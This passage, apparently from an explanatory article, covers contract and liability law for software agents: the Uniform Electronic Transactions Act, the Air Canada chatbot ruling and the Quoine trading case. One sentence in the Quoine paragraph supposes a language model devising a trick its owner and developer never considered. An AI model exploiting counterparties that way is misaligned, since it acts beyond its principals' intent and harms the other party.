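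The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms, so an owner usually can't escape a deal just because software made it. The Act sometimes lets a person cancel a deal after making a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. This right doesn't cover mistakes by the person's own agent, which fall under ordinary contract law.

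Companies can also be liable for what their software tells customers. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trading program sold a digital currency for about 250 times its market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, but Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that it had no right to do so. To decide whether the seller had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked at what the program's author knew. This approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is less clear whose knowledge should count when a language model comes up with a trick that neither its owner nor its developer had considered.

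The law offers the least help when an agent gets its owner slightly worse terms. Courts do not normally undo a sale because one side paid too much, and Sharp and colleagues write that it is hard to assign responsibility under product liability law when a better agent simply outcompetes another. If the weaker agent worked as its maker described and the stronger one made no false statements, the owner who paid $490 for the camera would probably have no claim against anyone.
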